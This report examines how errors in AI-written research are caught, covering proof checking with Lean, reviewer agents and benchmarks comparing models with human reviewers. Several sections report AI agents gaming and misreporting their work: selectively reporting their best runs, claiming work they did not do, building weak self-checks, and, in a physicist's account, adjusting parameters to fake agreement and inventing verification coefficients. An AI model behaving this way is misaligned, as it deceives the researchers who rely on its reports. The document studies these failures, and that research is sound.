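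The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 of 656 papers in the earlier group and two of 137 in the later one. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 papers would have had major errors, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 1%. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The larger fall in minor errors, from 200 papers to 22, also suggests that errors became less common.

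The newer papers are more reliable if authors are fixing errors before they post, but they may be no better than before if errors in AI-written arguments are harder for models to detect. The counts are consistent with both of Gehrunger's explanations, so experts would probably have to read a sample of the newer papers closely to find out which is right.

A proof can contain a false step even when the theorem is true, and searching for counterexamples to the theorem will not reveal that error.

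### One sign error and three withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model. The next day, the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to OpenAI's notice, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

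OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch quotes, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he was not surprised that one error had affected three papers, and he suspected more errors would turn up.

Three withdrawals in 722 is about 0.4%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the error rate because mathematicians had had the papers for only a day, and many of the arguments take experts far longer to check. On the other hand, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level.

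A reviewer agent that checked the three manuscripts separately could have found the error in one and still passed the other two. Reviewer agents need a record of which results depend on which, so that when they find an error, they recheck every result that depends on the faulty step.

Sign errors are also hard to rank by importance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source language models, notes that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, because both can involve only a couple of symbols. A dropped minus sign can invalidate a theorem, but it does no damage if the next line restores it, so the agent has to follow the sign through the rest of the argument to judge how serious the error is.

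*K2-Horizon* also introduces MathErrataBench, which tests how well models find issues in research mathematics papers. *K2-Horizon* cautions that planting errors, the usual way to build such a test, can produce errors no mathematician would make.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker would have caught the sign error if the whole argument had been written in a form it could read. The most widely used one is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel applies the same rules whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote the proof.

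Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate. For the rest, OpenAI warns in its description of the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

Formal checking also works on ordinary research papers, although it gives more qualified answers there. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a set of language model agents that use Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. Its developers tested it on three published papers with known errors. They also asked the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the proofs in Lean without KAPPA, once as an agent and once in a chat. All three approaches found the published error in every paper. The model may have seen corrected versions during training, so the test may be too easy to show which approach finds errors best.

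KAPPA costs more than asking the model directly, because several agents and a mechanical audit check every statement, proof and finding. But it produces Lean files that anyone can check without a language model. For two of the three papers, these files refute a step of the original proof.

Many of KAPPA's other verdicts are conditional. If a proof uses a result from another paper, the Lean version can list that result as an assumption. The kernel then confirms that the theorem follows if the assumption is true. A reviewer agent that reports only "proof verified" omits this important condition.

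A "verified" proof can also rest on other unstated assumptions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, lists what the kernel does not check. A file can add its own axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. It can contain the command "sorry", which marks a gap and lets Lean accept everything built on it. Some shortcuts also rely on Lean's compiler, so the user has to trust much more code than the kernel. A reviewer agent can detect all of these automatically because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

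No command can confirm that the formal statement is the one the author meant. Suppose the hospital wants to prove that readmissions did not rise on any ward, and an agent writes this in Lean as "readmissions before minus readmissions after is at least zero". Because readmissions are counts, the agent uses Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 12 − 15 as 0. The statement is then true for any counts, and the kernel will accept a proof of it even if readmissions doubled.

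According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, faced the same difficulty when it assembled 68 open problems in Lean. A Google project had already formalised 50 of them, and Epoch AI had an AI system formalise the other 18. The statements are fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

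Reading a formal statement is still far less work than reading a long proof. A theorem's statement may take ten lines of Lean and its proof ten thousand, and a mathematician who knows the problem has to read only the ten lines and the definitions behind them. The definitions need the same care as the statement, because the kernel wouldn't catch a wrong minus sign there either.

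## Errors that neither the manuscript nor the record shows

Suppose the hospital's research assistant has fixed everything its reviewer agent found. The numbers in the report match the output file, recalculating them from the patient records gives the same results, and every citation supports its sentence. The report's conclusion that the new discharge procedure shortens stays can still be wrong, for reasons that appear in neither the text nor the code behind the reported numbers. The table gives six such reasons, each with an invented example.

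| Cause | Example | What a reviewer agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | The author agent tried 20 analyses and reported the best one | A log of every run |
| An obstacle not mentioned | The file of December discharges was missing, so the agent left December out | The same log, with its error messages |
| Data that were wrong on arrival | The database ends a stay when the patient moves to a waiting lounge | A second source on the same patients |
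| An unsuitable method, carried out correctly | The median leaves out patients who are still in hospital | The raw data and permission to run another analysis |
| A missing comparison | Stays also fell on wards that kept the old procedure | Data from those wards |
| A relevant paper not cited | An earlier trial found no effect | A literature search |

### Discarded runs and missing files

Suppose the procedure has no effect, and the author agent tries 20 analyses with different dates, wards and exclusions. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 is

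$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If a researcher tries 20 variants of an analysis and reports only one that reaches p < 0.05, the chance of a false positive is well above 5%, though lower than if the variants didn't overlap. The reported analysis still passes every check on its numbers, because its p-value follows from its test statistic and rerunning it gives the same result. The execution record for the reported number may not include the other 19 analyses, since they didn't produce it.

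Research agents do select results in this way. *Beyond fabrication* summarises InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked two open-source AI research systems for the same fault and for leaked test data, misused metrics and poorly chosen benchmarks. They found several of these failures, of varying severity, and warned that people can easily overlook them. They want journals and conferences to require records of the automated workflow with every AI-generated paper.

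A newer model may be worse at mentioning what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

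If the hospital's author agent tried and failed to open the December file, the log contains an error message, and a reviewer agent can flag that the report does not mention it. If the author agent never tried, the log contains nothing unusual, and the reviewer agent would have to compare the files used with a list of the files the analysis needed.

### Wrong data, unsuitable methods and missing comparisons

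Under the hospital's new procedure, patients who are ready to leave wait in a lounge, and the database records their stay as ending when they enter the lounge. If they typically wait half a day, the recorded median stay falls by about half a day even if everyone goes home at the same time as before. Every calculation from this database repeats the error. Meal or pharmacy records might show that the patients were still in the building, but the reviewer agent would need a reason to check them. A nurse on the ward would already know about the lounge.

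An unsuitable method can be easier to detect because the evidence may already be in the data. Suppose nine patients arrived on 25 December and the data end on 31 December. Five went home after 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 days, and four are still in hospital. A script that uses only completed stays gives a median of 3 days. The median for all nine is 5 days, however long the remaining four patients stay, because they have already stayed more than 5 days.

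If the report describes its figure as the median of completed stays, the description is true and recomputing the median gives 3 again. But leaving out unfinished stays makes a new procedure look better than it is, because the long stays that began under it have not ended yet. A reviewer agent that has the rows for all nine patients can include the four unfinished stays and find that the median changes.

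The report may also lack a comparison. Suppose the median stay fell by 0.6 days on wards with the new procedure and by 0.5 days on wards without it. The procedure then probably accounts for only about 0.1 days of the fall. A reviewer agent can calculate this if it has data from both groups of wards. If the hospital introduced the procedure everywhere at once, this comparison is impossible, and the report should include the caveat that something else may have shortened the stays.

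### Defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers

The largest study of such problems, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used real research questions. The team worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, and chose 15 papers by these scientists in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, a scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up and set the conditions it had to meet.

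Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, including a rule that every reported number must be traceable to a log. The agents could search the web and had no time limit. If one stopped early, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

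A judge agent running GPT-6 Astra then examined each paper together with its code and logs. It answered specific questions about integrity, completeness and scientific success four times per submission, and the researchers took the majority answer. No submission met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity, many in several ways.

| Integrity defect | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
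| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports results for the baseline | 15 |
| The code contains typed-in results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

A reviewer agent with only the manuscript would have missed most examples of the three most common defects, because finding them requires the code or the logs. *Beyond fabrication*, which reanalysed the verdicts, describes one paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another that reports ten repeated runs when the agent made nine. Both claims are plausible, and checking citations and arithmetic would not expose them. Lee and colleagues did not have the judge review the manuscripts without the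 code and logs, so nobody has measured how many of the 114 would have passed.

The figure of 114 also depends on a strict standard. Each submission was graded on about 18 integrity questions and failed if one answer was wrong. If 90% right answers had been enough to pass, 104 submissions would still have failed. The choice of judge makes a bigger difference. *Beyond fabrication* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 submissions it graded, while the original judge had passed six of them. By either count, most of the papers had at least one defect.

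The judge found failures due to selective reporting on only 5% of the relevant questions. This may be an underestimate, because the judge worked from the files each agent left behind and could find discarded runs only if those files contained some trace of them.

Lee and colleagues also read the step-by-step logs of 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four versions of its method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It then built a completeness check from the same script, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned runs had never started. Nothing had failed, so there was no error message, and the gap could be found only by comparing the runs with the original plan.

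In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 simulated a quantum system and checked that the result was stable at finer resolution and that energy was conserved. The agent later noticed that both checks were "blind to a constant coefficient error". A simulation with the wrong coefficient can pass both because it accurately simulates a different system.

### A physics paper with adjusted results

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, saw similar behaviour while supervising a single paper. In *vibe physics*, an account that Anthropic published in 2026, he describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation using only text prompts. The calculation predicts the shape of the debris from particle collisions near a point where the standard approximations break down. Schwartz chose a problem he could solve himself so that he could check every step.

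Claude soon produced a professional-looking draft with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely and questioned a term that seemed wrong, Claude admitted that it had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of finding the errors.

Schwartz later asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources. Claude decided that one source made the band too wide and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. A reviewer agent that compared the plotting code with Schwartz's instructions could have caught this. Looking at the plot would not have been enough, because the correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the faked one.

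Claude found errors when asked to check its own work, but after a few days of corrections it reported no more, although serious ones remained. When Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas reduced to known results, it wrote "verification" documents that contained invented coefficients. The coefficients did not appear in the paper, so comparing the documents with it exposed the invention.

The most serious error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the error at first, then needed hours to confirm it. After he told Claude which part was wrong and instructed it to derive that part from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

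Schwartz also had to tell Claude which cross-checks physicists normally use, because Claude had trouble knowing what to check. Claude could do each one in about five minutes, and each revealed mistakes in the equations or the code.

GPT and Gemini also reviewed the calculations, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. His account covers one project and a model that is now about a year old, so it can't establish how often current models make the same mistake together. In this project, the outcome depended heavily on a supervisor who knew the answer should look different.

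### Papers missing from a literature review

A support check starts from a citation, so it cannot detect a relevant paper that the author agent never cited. Lecoq's team uses Claude Science to produce long literature reviews. In Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Lecoq says that these reviews cover far more papers than human-written ones, but that the tool occasionally makes mistakes and cannot read paywalled papers. A review could therefore describe every cited paper correctly and get a clean report, yet leave out the most important trial.

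Lecoq also found the tool weak at judging the quality of papers. If four small studies support a claim and one large trial contradicts it, a count of papers favours the claim, while an expert might trust the trial. Lecoq could instruct Claude to weigh quality to some extent, but he thinks this needs more work. He also thinks human reviewers are better at connecting distant ideas.

The two other scientists Mackenzie interviewed liked the tool's checks and records. Stephen Francis of the University of California, San Francisco, said that early testers had asked for a "replication" button that would make the AI review its own output sceptically, and that this noticeably improved accuracy. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, liked that the tool shows its code and reasoning step by step. All three scientists plan to keep using it. Their comments are impressions rather than measurements, and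 Anthropic had given Francis and Lecoq early access.

A literature search can find some missing papers, but deciding which ones matter is harder. In *Into the Unknown*, 63 of the 135 submissions failed requirements on literature or originality. One expert complained that a submission summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because the submission compared its method with several others.

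### What more access would catch

With the full research log, a reviewer agent could catch discarded runs, ignored error messages and claims about work that never happened, but it would still have to interpret the log correctly. In *Beyond fabrication*, human annotators examined 256 numbers from the AI-written papers and found 53 that lacked support. Of these, 47 were real values from the agents' files that belonged to something else, such as a baseline's score reported for the new method. Given the same file extracts as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 47.

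A script that compared the words around each number with the labels in the files rejected more of these errors, accepting only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers. But it could confirm only about a quarter of all the numbers it checked. Most of the rest were correct, so a person or another agent would have to check them.

The log is also often incomplete. In Lee and colleagues' study, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the files or records the task required, which included timestamped plans, logs for each training run and records of failed attempts. If the author agent can choose what to save, it can leave out the evidence that a reviewer agent needs most.

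With raw data and permission to run new analyses, a reviewer agent could look for other errors by including the patients who are still in hospital, comparing the two groups of wards or testing Schwartz's formula in a case with a known answer. The Claude Science reviewer doesn't re-run analyses, so it would do none of these. Repeating long experiments could also take a reviewer agent many hours. Lee and colleagues' agents spent an average of about 14 hours on each submission, while grading took about 28 minutes.

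If a reviewer agent tries 20 alternative analyses, one may contradict the report by chance. The agent should therefore choose the analysis that would settle the question before running it, and log every attempt.

Finding other errors requires knowledge of the field or of the place where the data came from. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise some of the AI-written papers, then compared their comments with the judge's verdicts. The verdicts matched 104 of 133 comments on major weaknesses, but only 35 of 73 on scientific quality and impact. The judge used questions that the scientists had helped to write and correct, so a reviewer agent with only general instructions might do worse.

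Experts can put some of their knowledge into the reviewer agent's instructions. The hospital's statistician could require every analysis of stays to account for patients who have not gone home, and every claim about the procedure to include a comparison with unaffected wards. It is harder to anticipate that the database ends a stay when the patient enters the waiting lounge, and someone who works in the lounge would have to mention it.

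## How many errors agents and human reviewers catch

In a spring 2025 test, the best language model found 21% of the errors in a set of scientific papers. In July 2026, a newer model found 99% of the errors in a different test. Models improved a great deal between the two tests, but the tests also differed in where the errors came from and how they scored answers. The source of the errors and the scoring method matter just as much when interpreting an October 2026 comparison, in which the best model found more than three times as many errors as human reviewers.

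### Natural errors and planted errors

If the hospital wanted to test a reviewer agent on its own reports, it could collect old reports that it later had to correct. These contain *natural errors*, which the writers made unintentionally and which became known through a correction, a retraction or expert review. Or it could add *planted errors* to sound reports, for example by changing a median of 4.7 days to 4.2. Planted errors are inserted on purpose to measure how many a reviewer catches.

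Planted errors are easy to create, and the tester knows where each one is, but they may not resemble the errors people make. A tester who changes a median from 4.7 to 4.2 in one sentence may leave the correct number in a table, so an agent can find the error by comparing the two. An analyst who ran the wrong query would probably report the wrong median everywhere, so the same comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

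Natural errors are realistic, but the list of them is rarely complete. A corrected report may still contain errors that nobody has noticed, and an agent that finds one is marked as raising a false alarm. The known errors are also unrepresentative. An error in a journal article usually becomes public because a reader found it after the journal's reviewers missed it. A collection of such errors leaves out those that reviewers caught before publication, which were probably easier to find, and those that nobody has caught yet, which are probably harder.

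The choice can change a tool's score considerably, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the citation tests by Shi and colleagues.

### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from real errors in scientific papers. The researchers collected candidate errors from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers, and from authors' withdrawal notes on arXiv. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could detect it from the paper alone. This left 91 errors in 83 papers; 32 of the errors had led to retractions and 59 to corrections.

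Each model received the text and figures of a paper and had to list every error with its location. A finding counted as correct only if its location matched that of a known error and another model agreed that both descriptions referred to the same problem. Every other finding counted as a false alarm. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with a recall of 10.1% and a precision of 3.1%.

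At those rates, o3 reported roughly 315 findings in each pass through the 83 papers, and about 19 of them matched the list. Even if those 315 findings had included all 91 errors, its precision would have been only 29%.

Some of the unmatched findings may have been real errors. Experts examined what o3 and Gemini had reported on two of the papers and found one such case. Gemini had flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, making it 10,000 times too small. Nobody had reported this error before, so it counted as a false alarm. Son and colleagues conclude that such cases are highly unlikely, but two papers are little evidence for that.

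Other findings came from misreading. One chemistry paper gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, yet every synthesis used acid at 0.2 moles per litre. o3 reported this as a contradiction, but the lower figures referred to the final mixture and the higher one to the acid before mixing. The paper did not state the dilution explicitly, and o3 did not infer it.

The mix of errors also affects the score. Of the 91 errors, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and o3 found none of these in four attempts. It found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in the same number of attempts. In a single attempt, it found 34.6% of the 48 errors that a reader could detect without the figures.

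These models are well over a year old, so the 21.1% reflects what was possible in early 2025. It also can't be compared with a human reviewer's score on planted errors, because SPOT includes only errors that the published papers' reviewers missed.

### More guesses, and what a wrong one costs

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on papers with errors planted by language models. The papers were accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and were recent enough that the tested models had probably not seen them. To plant an error, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 listed a paper's main claims and then rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held.

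To select difficult errors, the researchers dropped any that the planting model judged too easy or found when it read the altered paper in a new session. This left 39% of the errors Gemini planted and 7% of those GPT 5 planted. The final test has 713 altered papers with one planted error each.

The models knew that they were looking for errors, and each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. GPT 5 did best, but its score depended heavily on how many of its guesses counted:

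| Guesses counted | Errors found by GPT 5 |
|---|---|
| First only | 9.0% |
| First three | 19.2% |
| All ten | 39.1% |

The scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a model allowed ten guesses for one planted error can find the error and still send a reader to nine unrelated passages.

The filter, by contrast, lowers every model's score, because it removes the easy errors and leaves only those that a strong model had already missed. GPT 5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had planted but only 30.9% of those it had planted itself, all of which it had missed once before. Those earlier misses explain only part of the gap, since DeepSeek's model also did worse on GPT 5's errors, finding 28.3% of them and 39.3% of Gemini's.

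Machine-learning researchers examined 58 of the planted errors and judged 57 to be genuine. They also checked the automatic scoring of whether the models had found the errors. In the 253 cases where two people agreed, the automatic score matched their verdict 246 times.

For *SciReview* (2026), experts wrote research texts and planted a few conceptual errors in each. The errors had to be plausible in context, have serious consequences and not be detectable by a simple lookup. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall in the test, finding 62% of the errors on average.

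*SciReview* also scored the models under a much stricter rule, which gave no credit to a run with any false alarms. GPT-5.4, which had the highest recall, fell to 10%. If its recall was about the same in every run, roughly five runs in six contained a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45% under this rule, and experts rated its reviews the best overall.

The harsh rule suits a user who would act on every finding without checking it. Plain recall may be a more relevant measure for an author agent that can check a finding against the output file in seconds.

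### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

Between January and April 2026, a project by two economists at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. The economists needed a way to check more papers than people could read, so they developed a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and a test of how well models detect errors of those types. They ran the test on 80 configurations (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026, *Verifying the Verifiers*).

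In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, found about 30% of the planted errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. These results are much better evidence of progress than a comparison between SPOT and a later test, because the error types and scoring method stayed the same.

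The lowest price for checking with 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Groups of models, most of them free to download, gave especially good value.

The 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall drops when a paper contains more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured this with two errors per paper, on a smaller set of configurations that does not yet include all the newest models. Real drafts often have several errors, as did most of the AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues examined.

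Even without such a drop, misses add up. If a checker finds each error with probability $r$, independently of the others, its chance of finding all $n$ errors in a paper is

$$P(\text{all found}) = r^n$$

If a paper has five errors, a checker that misses one error in six will find all five about 40% of the time, and one that misses one in 100 will find them all 95% of the time. The real figures are lower if extra errors make each one harder to find. One remedy, affordable at current prices, is to fix the errors the agent found and run it again on the corrected paper, which has fewer errors left.

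The economists also measured precision by having an expert judge whether the errors reported by Codex 5.5 were real. Codex 5.5 had the highest recall when they selected it. Codex 5.6 Sol, which reached 99% recall, came later, so the 99% recall and the precision result describe different models. Combining them could make either model look better or worse than it is.

The models also gave confidence scores. These are well *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of verdicts with 90% confidence are right. With calibrated scores, a team could accept the confident verdicts and have people check the rest. In CRED, the scores were too poorly calibrated to decide when a paper needs no human review. In SPOT, they were of little use because most were close to zero, and only two of 498 were at full confidence.

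CRED also measures recall only for the types of error on its list. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that the list covers every error a reviewer could verify, and they expect to revise it, much as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases.

### Fifteen models and 607 human reviewers

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv that compared how well 15 language models and human reviewers found errors planted in clinical trial manuscripts. According to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish news report on the preprint, the models found 53% to 96% of the errors and the humans found 27%.

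The human figure comes from a much older experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. To test whether training helps reviewers, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Over the course of the study, they sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Not everyone completed all three reviews, and between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

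On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%, and training made little difference. The 27% in the new comparison is slightly lower, perhaps because it includes the minor errors.

Reviewers caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. It undermines the whole trial, but less than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejecting a paper reported it, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

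Rust and colleagues gave the models the papers from the *BMJ* experiment and a second set of randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error, according to the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and 99% of those in the 2026 papers. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The 27% for human reviewers covers only the first set, because the *BMJ* reviewers never saw the second.

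### Is the comparison fair?

The team used the second set to address the objection that the models might already have known the texts. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that the *BMJ* papers were real published trials, which the experimenters had altered and stripped of the authors' names. A model that had read an original during training might notice the changes. It could not have done this with papers that appeared after its training ended, and Opus 5.5 did no worse on the 2026 set, so memory of the papers is an unlikely explanation for its score.

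Familiarity with the types of error is harder to rule out. Both sets use the same 14 types, and guides to judging clinical trials cover flaws like biased randomisation. A reviewer agent that checks for a standard list of flaws is useful, but a high score on those flaws doesn't show how it would handle others.

The human reviewers did not know that the papers contained planted errors, and a reviewer who found biased randomisation may have seen no point in listing eight more problems. The 27% therefore covers only the errors that reviewers reported, which may be fewer than they noticed. However, reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if many had stopped at the first fatal flaw.

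Instructions also affect how many errors models find. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-4 found few flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked to find errors. The best comparison would give people and models the same instructions. If only the models were asked to find errors, part of their lead would come from that instruction.

More time would probably not have closed the gap. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent nearly two hours on a manuscript. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes on average.

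The human data are also almost 20 years old. Today's reviewers might do better, since they have had more time to get used to guidelines for reporting trials. But in the most recent trial that *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions, an additional review based on such guidelines led to small improvements at most. Raising reviewers from 27% to near 96% would take a far larger effect.

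Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, decided which errors each review had found. A judge from the same company as the winner might favour a review that sounds like its own. Rust and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the judges blind and giving them a fixed answer key, which requires less subjective judgement than an overall rating. Favouritism is also unlikely to explain most of the gap, because GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 94%.

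False alarms are a more serious problem for anyone using these results, because the 96% and the 27% are both recall figures and don't count them. A model that listed 40 faults in every manuscript could match most of the 14 errors on the key, and the key would not show whether the other faults it listed were real. A user would need to know each model's precision at the length of review it wrote.

Journals also seldom rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find

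$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^3 \approx 61\%$$

This is more than the weakest model found but far less than the best one did. Real panels would do somewhat worse than 61%, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, such as biased randomisation.

None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for the best models. There is good evidence that current models report more of the standard flaws in a trial manuscript than a typical reviewer does. The evidence for the exact ratio is weaker because the ratio depends on old data and on reviews written for a different purpose.

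### Why the scores are so far apart

The table compares the best recall in each test.

| Test | Errors | Best model | Recall | Effect of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT (Son and colleagues) | Natural | o3 | 21% | Reported as precision (6%) |
| FLAWS (Xi and colleagues) | Planted by models, easy ones removed | GPT 5 | 39% in ten guesses | None |
| *SciReview* | Planted by experts | GPT-5.4 | 62% | Score falls to 10% under the strictest rule |
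| CRED (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott) | Planted, one per paper | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | Precision measured on an earlier model |
| Rust and colleagues | Planted, 14 types | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | None on the recall figure |

The rows run from the oldest model to the newest, except for the last two, and the scores mostly rise down the table. Model age probably explains more of the spread in scores than anything else. Within CRED, recall rose by about 70 percentage points in eighteen months.

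In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the planted errors in CRED, and o3 found 35% of the natural errors in SPOT that did not depend on figures. The similar rates may be a coincidence, since the tests cover different fields, but they suggest that SPOT's low scores came more from weak models and hard images than from the use of natural errors.

By 2026, the choice of test made a bigger difference. The best models missed one error in six in CRED in February, while GPT-5.4 missed more than one in three in *SciReview*. The best single systems caught just over 70% of the planted errors in the tests by Litvak and by Nguyen and colleagues. Only CRED and the clinical trial test have produced scores above 95%, and both use a fixed list of error types within one field. Policy evaluations and clinical trials can go wrong in well-known ways, so it's easier to know what to look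 for. But these two tests also used the newest models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the lists. Running Opus 5.5 on *SciReview* would help separate the two explanations.

Extra attempts can raise a score without any improvement in the model. GPT 5's score in FLAWS more than quadrupled when it was allowed ten guesses instead of one. In SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. A user who runs an agent once and reads only its top finding should expect results closer to the single-guess and single-run scores.

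### Which review do readers prefer?

Another way to compare people and models is to ask which of two reviews is better. King and Worthington (2026) did this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, using unusually good human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who responded to a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high in quality.

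The study used 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with instructions written for it and access to the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews without being told who had written them, and rated the AI reviews better on every criterion by wide margins. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews, and no fabricated sources.

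Models may prefer text that other models wrote, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge some of the pairs. Three editors chose Claude's review in 26 of 30 comparisons, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report.

These results don't show how many errors either side caught, because nobody had a list of the errors in the 124 papers. Suppose one review of the hospital's report makes a dozen clear and helpful suggestions, and another only points out that the median leaves out patients still in hospital. Most readers would call the first review better, although the second contains the comment the hospital most needs.

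King and Worthington also did not measure whether papers improved after revision. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the evidence a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers. He argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

Other comparisons have given mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

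### What experts think of each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, came closer to counting errors by having scientists judge each criticism in the reviews separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

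On a score that combined all three, a reviewer agent running GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from that reviewer. Comparing agents with the best human on each paper sets a high bar. However, the agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer limited to five points will tend to leave out trivial ones, which raises the average score.

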